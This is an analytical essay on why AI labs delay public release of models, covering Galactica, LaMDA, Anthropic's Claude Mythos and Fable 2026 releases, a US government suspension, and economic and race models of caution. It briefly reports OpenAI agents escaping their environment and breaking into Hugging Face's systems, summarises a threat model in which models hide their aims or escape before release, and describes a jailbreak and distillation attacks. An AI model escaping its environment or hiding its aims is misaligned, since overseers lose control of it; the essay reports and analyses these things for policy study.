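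On 15 November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, which it had trained on a curated collection of scientific knowledge. According to *Galactica* (2022), the model solved 20.4 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of difficult mathematics questions, compared with 8.8 per cent for Google's PaLM, which had more than four times as many parameters. It also did much better than GPT-3 on a test of scientific equations.

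People who tried the public demo found that Galactica wrote nonsense in the style of a scientific paper. It invented articles and attributed them to real scientists, and it produced an encyclopaedia entry on the history of bears in space. The tests had not caught this because most of their questions had correct answers. When a user asked for an article about something that did not exist, the model still continued the text in the most plausible way. Scientists complained that its output was dangerous because it sounded authoritative. Meta took the demo down after two days, though researchers could still download the model.

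Meta had no search advertising business to protect, so its willingness to launch fits the idea that Google delayed out of fear for its own. But both of Meta's models were research projects, and Meta did not present either as a finished product for the general public. Giving away a research model is a smaller step than adding a chatbot to Google Assistant, which LaMDA's builders had wanted to do.

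### Are large firms judged more harshly?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in January 2023 that Google and Meta had held back from launching something like ChatGPT because they had much more to lose than a start-up if their systems gave false answers. Jeff Dean had told Google's employees much the same a month earlier. Both men were explaining why their companies had fallen behind, so they had a motive to make this argument, but it may still be right.

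Galactica and ChatGPT come fairly close to a test of whether errors hurt a large company more than a small one. They appeared fifteen days apart and both invented facts, but Meta took Galactica offline after criticism, while ChatGPT became a sensation. However, the products also had different uses. Meta offered Galactica to scientists, for whom an invented reference is a serious fault, while people also used ChatGPT for poems and computer code. Alphabet's shares fell after Bard made a mistake about a telescope, which is clearer evidence that errors can be expensive for a large company. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so it did not face that risk.

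LeCun's argument does not explain why large companies behaved so differently. Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online despite embarrassing headlines. Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023 and kept it there, with limits on the length of conversations, after the chatbot wrote to a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. Both companies had well-known names at risk but little or no search revenue to lose. Google had a well-known name and a great deal of search revenue at risk, which fits the view that cannibalisation made it more cautious than the others. But people also relied on Google for correct answers far more than on Meta or Bing, so a chatbot that made things up threatened its reputation more.

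## Frontier models held back in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had become incumbents. Anthropic was worth $965 billion by June, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI dominated the consumer market with ChatGPT. Both companies kept frontier models, those at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, from the public for a time. Anthropic had no established product to protect when it withheld the first Claude in 2022, but it had one by 2026, so the innovator's dilemma could in principle apply to it too.

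### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Its staff had been using a version since 24 February, according to the blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*. Fortune had revealed the model's existence in March after a data leak.

Eleven large organisations got access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, as did more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they were to use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

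In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company explained that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.
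- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- Several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, could together turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

All three had patches by the time of the announcement, so outsiders could check them. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, which would let it prove later that it had known them. The danger was more serious than anything Google had documented in LaMDA, and it fell mostly on people other than Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison, who does not work for the company, found its reasons for restricting the model convincing (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to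 me*).

### From fifty partners to the public

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) warned that a general release would need safeguards that the company and, as far as it knew, all other AI developers had "yet to develop".

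A week later Anthropic released the model to everyone as Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards that pass risky requests about computer security, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing's partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguard sufficient.

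The two June announcements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic later said that it and outside testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The safeguards must therefore have existed in some form on 2 June. A generous reading is that Anthropic still lacked safeguards that were both strong and precise, and decided to launch with strong but imprecise ones. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for its research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and would block some legitimate work at first. In early data, at least 95 per cent of sessions never fell back on the older model.

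Penn told Fortune that Anthropic was releasing Fable because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. A company preparing to go public has good reason to want its best model on the market, but there is no direct evidence that the filing affected the release date.

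The partners had not finished their repairs either. Anthropic had said on 2 June that the partners could find flaws faster than people could check and patch them. When it released Fable a week later, it was relying on the safeguards to protect software that still had known flaws. Anthropic has since kept restricted access open, and in October it set up three levels for security professionals, who can apply to use its most capable models with fewer requests blocked.

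### Delays the government caused

Fable 5 was available to the public for three days. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To ensure compliance, the company switched both models off for all customers. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

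The order used export-control law and gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model found a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. The company added that nobody could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so holding every company to this standard would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but the government had given it only verbal evidence.

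Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" and said that a report from Amazon had apparently prompted it. The article also said it was hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company it disliked. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February.

Anthropic then worked with the government on a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 also returned, but a week later only a small group of American organisations could use it, according to Quartz (2026).

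OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 family of models on 26 June. It had planned to release them to everyone that day, but at the government's request it gave them only to about 20 partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models, and OpenAI then released them to everyone on 9 July.

| Model | Kept from the public | Days | Who decided |
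|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April to 9 June | 63 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | 19 | The Commerce Department |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | 13 | OpenAI, at the government's request |

Only the 63 days in the first row can be much evidence of a lab's own motives. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) complicates this slightly, because it also presents the phased release as OpenAI's response to uncertainty about how people might misuse the model. But the same announcement objects to this kind of government process as a "long-term default", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began his social media post about it with "Bad news".

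The government's formal policy was voluntary. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to let agencies examine powerful models before release, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as stopping short of formal licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank highly critical of the administration, argues that the action against Anthropic ten days later made the policy less voluntary in practice. A company that had watched a competitor lose its best product overnight, he reasons, would be unlikely to refuse a request. He allows that the action may have been legitimate.

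Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article in the online magazine Lawfare, lists some of what the public does not know: which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Since June 2026, outsiders can no longer assume that an American lab chose to wait when it releases a model late.

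### Would a better model hurt the labs' own sales?

A new Claude model competes with older ones, so Anthropic does have sales to cannibalise. Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, twice the price of Opus 4.8. If a task takes the same number of tokens on both models, Anthropic earns twice as much when a customer moves it to Fable. Penn said, however, that Fable's better performance lowers customers' overall cost per task. For that to be true, Fable would have to use less than half as many tokens, and Anthropic would earn less from the task than before. This cannibalisation does little harm to a company with more demand than it can meet, because it can sell any computing power it saves to other customers.

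OpenAI went further by releasing GPT-5.6 Terra, which roughly matches the company's previous flagship, GPT-5.5, at half the price. An incumbent protecting its profits would do this only if it expected a competitor to take the sales anyway, which is the situation Gilbert and Newbery described. Existing customers also did not hold the labs back in the way Christensen described. Businesses that already paid for Claude or ChatGPT wanted better models, which makes each new model a sustaining innovation.

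If Anthropic had been protecting Opus, we would also expect it to release Mythos when a rival was about to catch up. Fable came out 17 days before OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, and OpenAI reported that Sol, the largest version of the model, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one security test. But in early June Anthropic was predicting that many rivals would take another 6 to 12 months to build such models. Unless it was hiding what it knew, it did not expect to lose its lead soon.

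### Scarce computing power, price and publicity

Many people suspected a simpler commercial motive. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, published the week after the announcement, argued that Anthropic was already short of computing power for its existing models, so any chips running Mythos would be unavailable for other uses. Anthropic would lose the most by running Mythos for subscribers, who pay a flat fee however much they use.

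Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscriber pays $100 a month and uses one unit of computing power. If the same work takes five units on a new model, the subscriber still pays $100, but the company gives up four more units that it could have sold for $60 each, or $240 a month. It would make sense to keep the model from subscribers even though it wouldn't replace any of the company's existing profits.

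Large companies do ration computing power in this way. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company's cloud business would have grown by over 40 per cent if it had received all the newest chips, many of which went to Microsoft's own products and AI researchers. According to Stratechery, OpenAI faced an especially awkward version of the problem, because ChatGPT's many users took up chips that business customers would pay more for. This is the closest either lab comes to Christensen's dilemma, though here the established product is the one at risk of losing resources.

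There is good evidence that Anthropic was short of capacity. Users complained in April that Claude had got worse, and OpenAI told its investors that it was adding computing power faster than Anthropic. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and from 8 July they had to buy extra credits, according to The Free Press Journal. According to *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026), Anthropic said safety was its only motive, but doubts about this grew as its service became less reliable and outside analysts questioned how big an advance Mythos was.

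But scarcity does not explain why Anthropic limited Mythos to a closed list in April and turned away customers who would have paid full price. The company could have sold Mythos by the token to anyone and left it out of subscriptions, much as it later did with Fable. It also gave its partners up to $100 million in credits, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at $125 per million. Scarcity is a better explanation for the limits on Fable in July.

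The same objection applies to price. Stratechery noted that the restricted release favoured companies able and willing to pay a lot. But the public price in June was 60 per cent below Anthropic's April price for partners, so if Anthropic was trying to keep the model expensive, it soon stopped. The price might instead have fallen because the model had become cheaper to run, in which case cost could have been one reason to delay the public release.

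Stratechery also accused Anthropic of using disaster as a marketing tool and compared the company to the boy who cried wolf. But it added that the wolf does come at the end of the story, and it supported giving defenders a head start. Mythos did bring Anthropic attention shortly before the company filed to go public. Publicity may explain how vividly Anthropic described the danger, but it cannot explain nine weeks of lost sales, because the company could have made headlines and sold the model in the same week.

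### Stopping rivals from copying a model

A lab may also keep a model private because competitors can learn from its answers. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's responses to many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Labs do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can use distillation to acquire abilities far faster and more cheaply than by developing them itself.

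Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A model that only fifty known organisations can use is much harder to copy. Stratechery believed the accusations and argued that preventing distillation would also help Anthropic get chips more cheaply, because fewer companies would want chips to run free models if those models were worse.

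Fable 5 also passes requests to Opus 4.8 when they look like distillation. This shows that Anthropic took copying seriously, but it doesn't establish that concern about copying caused the delay. Preventing copying would be a commercial reason for secrecy, similar to the one behind Google DeepMind's withheld papers, but safety concerns could lead to the same policy, since whoever copies a dangerous model can leave out its safeguards.

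### Using the best model in-house

A lab's strongest model can be worth more to its own researchers than to its customers. If the model speeds up their research, the lab gets to its next model sooner, while competitors without access get no such help. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos six weeks before the company announced it and 105 days before the public could use it.

In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the model was more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only days earlier.

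OpenAI thus gained prestige from the model without opening it to competitors or customers. However, the proof is weak evidence about why OpenAI had not released the model. Any lab that is making progress will have a newer model than the one it sells, and OpenAI may still have been testing this one or looking for the computing power to run it. Its announcement, also in September, that it had built an "automated research intern" to help develop AI is a better sign that it was using AI to stay ahead, because AI research would help with that more than mathematics would.

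Anthropic has begun trying to stop customers from using its models for frontier AI research, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. A company that does this evidently thinks its models could help its rivals, but it might worry as much about speeding up the AI race as about losing its lead.

### The case against delay

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public while its own staff went on using it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written about four months after that internal use began, argues that such a policy may do more harm than good. The post is concerned with two disasters: an AI system takes control of the world for purposes of its own, or it does so on behalf of a few people. In a simplified form, the danger develops like this:

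1. A lab uses a new model internally to develop a more capable one.
2. It releases the more capable model, which takes over if it is able and inclined to.
3. If there is no takeover, the lab uses that model internally to develop another, and the process repeats.

The disaster happens after a public release, but the model acquired its aims earlier, when a previous model helped to build it inside the lab. A safety test just before release may therefore come too late, because by then the model might be able to hide its aims or escape, and the lab would be under great pressure to sell something so useful.

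Delaying release widens the gap between the models a lab uses and those everyone else knows about. The public and most politicians know less about what AI can do, outside safety researchers have to study weaker systems, and a few companies hold more of the power. The post tentatively recommends that labs not delay public deployment unless they also slow development and their own use. It also raises concerns about laws that apply mainly at release, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a risk report before deploying a frontier model publicly.

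The main argument for delay is that attackers can use a public model as easily as defenders can, so holding it back gives defenders time to prepare. The post accepts this for the near term, but argues that the medium-term effect is unclear and that delay is probably harmful in the long run, because society would face larger and more sudden jumps in ability. It concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, since the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But Anthropic had not claimed that it did. The company was worried about attacks on banks, hospitals and power grids, which could do a great deal of damage without threatening civilisation. A few weeks to make repairs before release might be well worth having against such attacks.

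Another objection is that releasing a model publicly helps other labs build dangerous systems sooner, because they can distill it or use it to automate their research. The post calls this plausibly the biggest downside of a release, but the post's guess is that the benefits outweigh it. One commenter replied that the sensible conclusion was to delay development and internal use as well.

Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample to the argument about public awareness. According to the post, giving a model to a limited group misses most of the benefits of a public release. Yet the April announcement set off the process that led to the June executive order, so politicians noticed Mythos although hardly anyone could use it. The argument is more persuasive about models that a lab doesn't announce. It is also a good argument against companies treating their own use of a model as safe by default.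 In August 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were meant to work in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, a kind of restraint that the post recommends and that slows a lab's own research.

### Calls for shared restraint

In September several people at the leading labs said publicly that the race was going too fast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend) well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but believed Anthropic was trying its best. He put the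 chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

According to Axios, they did not think a lab could safely slow down on its own, and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone. Dario Amodei had described the same prisoner's dilemma when he explained the delay of the first Claude. The Trump administration rejected a pause. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the United States could not stop because China would not.

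Pachocki published his warning three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The timing is consistent with his argument, since he wanted a limit on all labs, but it also means that the warning did not require OpenAI to give anything up. Such a limit could even help the leading labs by making it harder for others to catch up. Support for binding rules would be more convincing, because the company might have to give something up to follow them. But Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was answering a different complaint when he told Axios that the policy he would prefer was "to have one".

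## How to tell commercial caution from safety caution

Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each withheld a capable model from the public and cited safety as at least part of the reason. In most of these cases, outsiders could also point to a commercial reason. A simple decision rule makes it easier to see which facts would differ depending on the motive.

### A rule for releasing a model

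Suppose a company releases a model only when

B − C − R − wH > 0

- B is the new profit that the release would bring in.
- C is the profit that it would take from the company's existing products.
- R is the expected loss to the company when the model fails, through bad publicity, lawsuits or lost customers.
- H is the external harm that the release would add, meaning harm to other people that would not otherwise happen.
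- w is the weight that the company gives to that harm. It is 0 for a company that cares only about profit, and 1 for a company that minds a dollar of harm to strangers as much as a dollar of its own losses.

C is the cost behind the replacement effect, R is reputational and legal risk, and wH is concern for the public. Here is the rule for an entrant and an incumbent that have built the same chatbot, with invented numbers in millions of dollars and w = 0.5 throughout:

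| | Entrant, launching first | Incumbent, no rival yet | Incumbent, after a rival's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| R | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| H | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| wH | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| B − C − R − wH | 25 | −20 | 15 |
| Decision | Release | Wait | Release |

The incumbent and the entrant care equally about the public, and the chatbot is equally dangerous whichever company launches it. The entrant still launches it while the incumbent waits, because the incumbent has more to lose.

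If C were zero, the incumbent would have a total of 10 and would release the chatbot. If it had no reputation to lose, or gave no weight to the public, the total would be 0 and it would still wait. The incumbent's managers could therefore say truthfully that they worried about harm to the public, even though that worry did not change the decision.

A rival's launch changes almost every line. C falls because the incumbent will now lose some of its old profit to the rival whatever it does. R falls because the public has got used to chatbots making mistakes. H falls because people who would misuse a chatbot, or believe its errors, can already do so with the rival's. B falls a little because the rival has taken some customers.

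An outsider who sees only that a company held back a model and later released it cannot infer the motive. An incumbent with a B of 50 and a single worry that it values at 60 will wait, then release the model if a rival's launch cuts that worry to 20. It would behave the same way whether the worry was lost advertising, embarrassment or harm to strangers. Google's reversal after ChatGPT is consistent with all three, so it does not show that the company's earlier talk of safety was a pretext.

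But companies may be too quick to conclude that H has fallen. If each of ten labs reasons that its release adds little harm because the other nine have released theirs, the total harm may be large even though none of them counts it. An incumbent may also reach people its rival has not. Many Google Search users had never opened ChatGPT and were used to trusting what Google showed them.

*Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023) reports that Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, believed Google lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation. In the terms of the rule, B was too small to outweigh R. This would explain Google's caution without cannibalisation or concern for the public. Gebru suggested that after ChatGPT, Google might see a threat to its core business and decide to take the risk.

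A company can also lower R and H by restricting what its model will do instead of waiting to release it, but this may reduce B. Yann LeCun of Meta said that the public had found the company's BlenderBot boring "because it was made safe". For instance, BlenderBot would change the subject if a user asked about religion, whereas ChatGPT would discuss it.

### Where the motives overlap

One product feature can raise C, R and H together. Google employees had sent memos for years proposing a chat function for the search engine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but they understood the objections. A single direct answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. Google is also more liable if that answer is harmful or plagiarised, and more people may act on it if it is wrong. A manager could oppose the idea without deciding which of these objections mattered most.

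Trust is also a commercial asset. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several financial incentives for safety: customers pay more for products they trust, accidents damage a company's reputation, and careless companies face lawsuits and stricter regulation. These incentives weaken when customers cannot judge how safe a product is, which is common with AI, or when the harm falls on somebody else, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. Some harms from AI, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so widespread that it would be hard to hold any one company responsible.

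According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The best evidence that a company gives real weight to harm to others would therefore be a costly effort to protect people who are not its customers and who could neither sue nor embarrass it.

Self-interest can also shape what people sincerely believe. An executive whose division lives on advertising has a reason to find a report on the dangers of chatbots convincing, and then to find the same report overcautious once a competitor has launched. It is therefore more useful to ask whether Google's managers would have reached the same decision if the chatbot had threatened none of their revenue than to ask whether they meant what they said.

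### Evidence that can separate them

Delays that protect no existing profit, such as those of Google's image generators, GPT-2 and the first Claude, are the most useful for telling commercial caution from safety caution. Microsoft, by contrast, moved quickly. Communications Today reports that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided in the summer of 2022 that the new AI technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it, months before ChatGPT appeared. Ethicists and other employees had already warned that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking.

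Microsoft thus knew about many of the same dangers as Google but had a much smaller C, and it moved sooner. Its B was also larger, because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI and could hope to take searches from Google, and that would explain the difference too.

A company's response to requests for limited access is also evidence of its motives. Showing a chatbot to twenty outside researchers adds very little external harm and takes almost no clicks from advertisements, so a company that refuses must have another reason, such as fear of what the researchers would publish, secrecy or slow bureaucracy. Google turned down a limited release of Meena and refused when LaMDA's builders asked to share it with outside researchers.

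Google's own engineers also had difficulty getting access to its most advanced models before the "code red" of December 2022. A former employee quoted by Insurance Journal said engineers would often experiment with other companies' models first, then look for a way through the bureaucracy. An engineer inside Google poses little danger to the public, so this suggests bureaucracy, secrecy, or perhaps a shortage of computing power. Refusing limited access is easier to defend when even one careless or dishonest tester could do serious damage with the model.

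When competition makes a company lower its standards, we can look at which ones it lowers. Google still required a perfect score for child safety but was prepared to accept perhaps 80 or 85 per cent for fairness. A failure on child safety is easy to trace to the company and could be ruinous, while biased answers do a little harm to many people who may never notice. A company that cared mainly about R would make this choice, but so might one that cared about H, because harm to children is more serious. The two companies would be more likely to differ over a standard that protects outsiders from severe but untraceable harm, but the reported scores don't include one.

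Google stayed more careful with its search engine than with Bard. In May, Fortune (2023) described the company as wary of tampering with the engine that produced most of its revenue. C was largest for Search, but R and H probably were too, because people rely on Search for correct answers.

Waiting makes a product safer only if somebody uses the time to improve it. Google's record is mixed. In 2015 its Photos service labelled pictures of a Black programmer and a friend "gorillas". By 2018, according to Insurance Journal, Google had made searches for the word return nothing instead of correcting the underlying technology. This stopped the insult and the embarrassment but did not make the system better at recognising people. With LaMDA, by contrast, Google's researchers used the time to train the model to be safer.

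In 2021 Google also promised to double its AI ethics team. But one former employee told Insurance Journal that managers routinely discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work", and that this affected the employee's performance review. This is one person's account, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Google was waiting mainly for its ethics staff to finish their job.

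A company that delayed a chatbot to protect its advertising would probably have used the time to work out how to sell advertisements beside the chatbot's answers. Google was still experimenting with this in 2023, which is weak evidence that it had no such plan. It may simply have thought the problem was a long way off.

The last kind of evidence is what people wrote privately before they had any reason to defend the company. In Google's case, that means before October 2020, when the Justice Department sued over its search monopoly. Lima-Strong (2025) points out in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* that there was little sign at the time that AI would become so important to the case. An email from early 2020 about whether to release Meena would therefore be unusually valuable. Three people familiar with the process told the reporters quoted in Communications Today that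 Google had considered Meena too risky, but they were recalling this three years later and did not say who would have been at risk.

Testimony given during a lawsuit is weaker evidence, because everyone involved knows what is at stake. Elizabeth Reid, a Google search executive, denied at the 2023 trial that the company had rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. Search Engine Land had covered the events of that February, and its *Alternative facts?* found her denial not credible. Remarks at a large staff meeting are better evidence, but executives know that employees may leak them. At the meeting in December 2022, Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean both attributed Google's caution to its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They stressed R more than H.

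Google's internal reviewers did write about harm outside the company. Jen Gennai's Responsible Innovation group had documented that chatbots could give false information, enable mass harassment and hurt users who became emotionally attached to them. The last danger later appeared at Character.AI, and Google's leaders did not mention it when they publicly explained the delay. But recording possible harms was the group's job, so its documents establish that Google knew about the danger without showing that executives delayed the release because of it.

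An internal document can also reveal a commercial motive plainly. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He believed the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run simply because it had started first. Nobody has published an equally frank email about why Google held LaMDA back.

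### The cases compared

| Model | Threat to the company's own profits | Low-harm access | What changed under competition | Use of the waiting time | Early documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena and LaMDA (Google) | It could reduce search advertising | Google refused, then allowed a restricted app in 2022 | Reviews sped up and the bar for fairness fell | Researchers tuned LaMDA for safety | Papers report faults but not executives' reasons |
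| Imagen and Parti (Google) | There was almost none | Imagen got a small demo after about six months | Google's Gemini chatbot could draw people by early 2024 | Google made a demo that avoided pictures of people | Papers name misuse and bias |
| Gopher and Sparrow (DeepMind) | DeepMind had none, but Alphabet did | DeepMind planned a trial of Sparrow but never opened it | The merged lab promised "greater speed" | Researchers attacked the models and wrote rules | The Sparrow paper says its rules were not ready |
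| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | There was none | Outside researchers studied it, and smaller versions came first | Others had released larger models before the full version came out | OpenAI looked for misuse | OpenAI gave its reasons at the start |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | There was none | Limited deployment began only after ChatGPT | Anthropic released it once rivals had caught up | Anthropic used it for safety research | The public explanation dates from 2023 |
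| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | It was small, because demand exceeded supply | More than fifty organisations got access | No rival had clearly caught up | Partners looked for flaws to repair | Anthropic gave reasons and some checkable examples |

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and Anthropic's handling of Mythos look most like caution about external harm, because both companies gave limited access early and used the delay to study or reduce the danger. Google's handling of LaMDA is much harder to classify, because Google did real safety work but also refused access that would have done little harm, and it had a large business to protect.

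### Why the motive matters for policy

A company that delays a model because it has no serious competitor may release it as soon as it has one, whether or not the model has become safer. A regulator that relies on such caution is relying on the company's market power, and anything that weakens that power, including a successful antitrust case, could bring riskier products to market sooner. Regulators should therefore not treat an incumbent's restraint as a substitute for rules. This risk is still a poor argument for monopoly, which also keeps useful products from people and lets one company decide what is safe.

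*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a team with a lead over its competitors can give up some of that lead to be safer. In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can get ahead by choosing a lower s. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

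Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader, whose safety level is s, is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where 1 − e is the value it places on a safe win by the leader. It is therefore tempted to overtake whenever s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the leader can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without tempting the second team to overtake.

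With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe. A lead therefore works much like market power, and a leader that loses it will cut safety even though its values, including its dread of disaster, have not changed.

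Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. The model is very simple, with one race, one winner and one choice of safety level. A chatbot that gets facts wrong is nothing like the disaster in the model, so the model is a better guide to frontier models than to LaMDA.

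Some experimental evidence supports the idea that falling behind makes people careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants had far less at stake than executives do, but Google's behaviour in early 2023 fits the same pattern.

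Askell and colleagues treat the race as a problem of cooperation. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two labs each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the careless one earns 12. Each lab does better by being careless whatever the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Dario Amodei described. If a liability law then costs a careless lab 3, its payoff falls to 9 against a careful rival and 1 against a careless one. If p is the chance that the rival will be careful, a careful lab earns 10p on average and a careless lab earns 9p + (1 − p), or 8p + 1. Being careful is now the better choice when p is above one half.

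The law works partly by making each lab more confident that the other will be careful. Cooperation is also easier when a lab loses little by being careful alone, and when carelessness by all labs would badly harm everyone. To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, but they do not believe this, and they warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. A lab that thinks all its rivals' talk of safety is a pretext has less reason to be careful itself.

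They also question whether being first is as valuable as Schillace thought, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the first one's mistakes. Google's recovery after ChatGPT is a good example. Labs may therefore race for a smaller advantage than they expect.

Even companies that care only about profit may hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If they get too far ahead of that research, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. In between, either outcome is possible. So restraint does not prove that a lab gives any weight to the public, because a large enough disaster would also hurt the lab's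 own profits.

The two race models give opposite results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, since nobody can then see a rival close behind. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting to each other. AI labs also make these decisions repeatedly, which favours openness about what they have built in-house.

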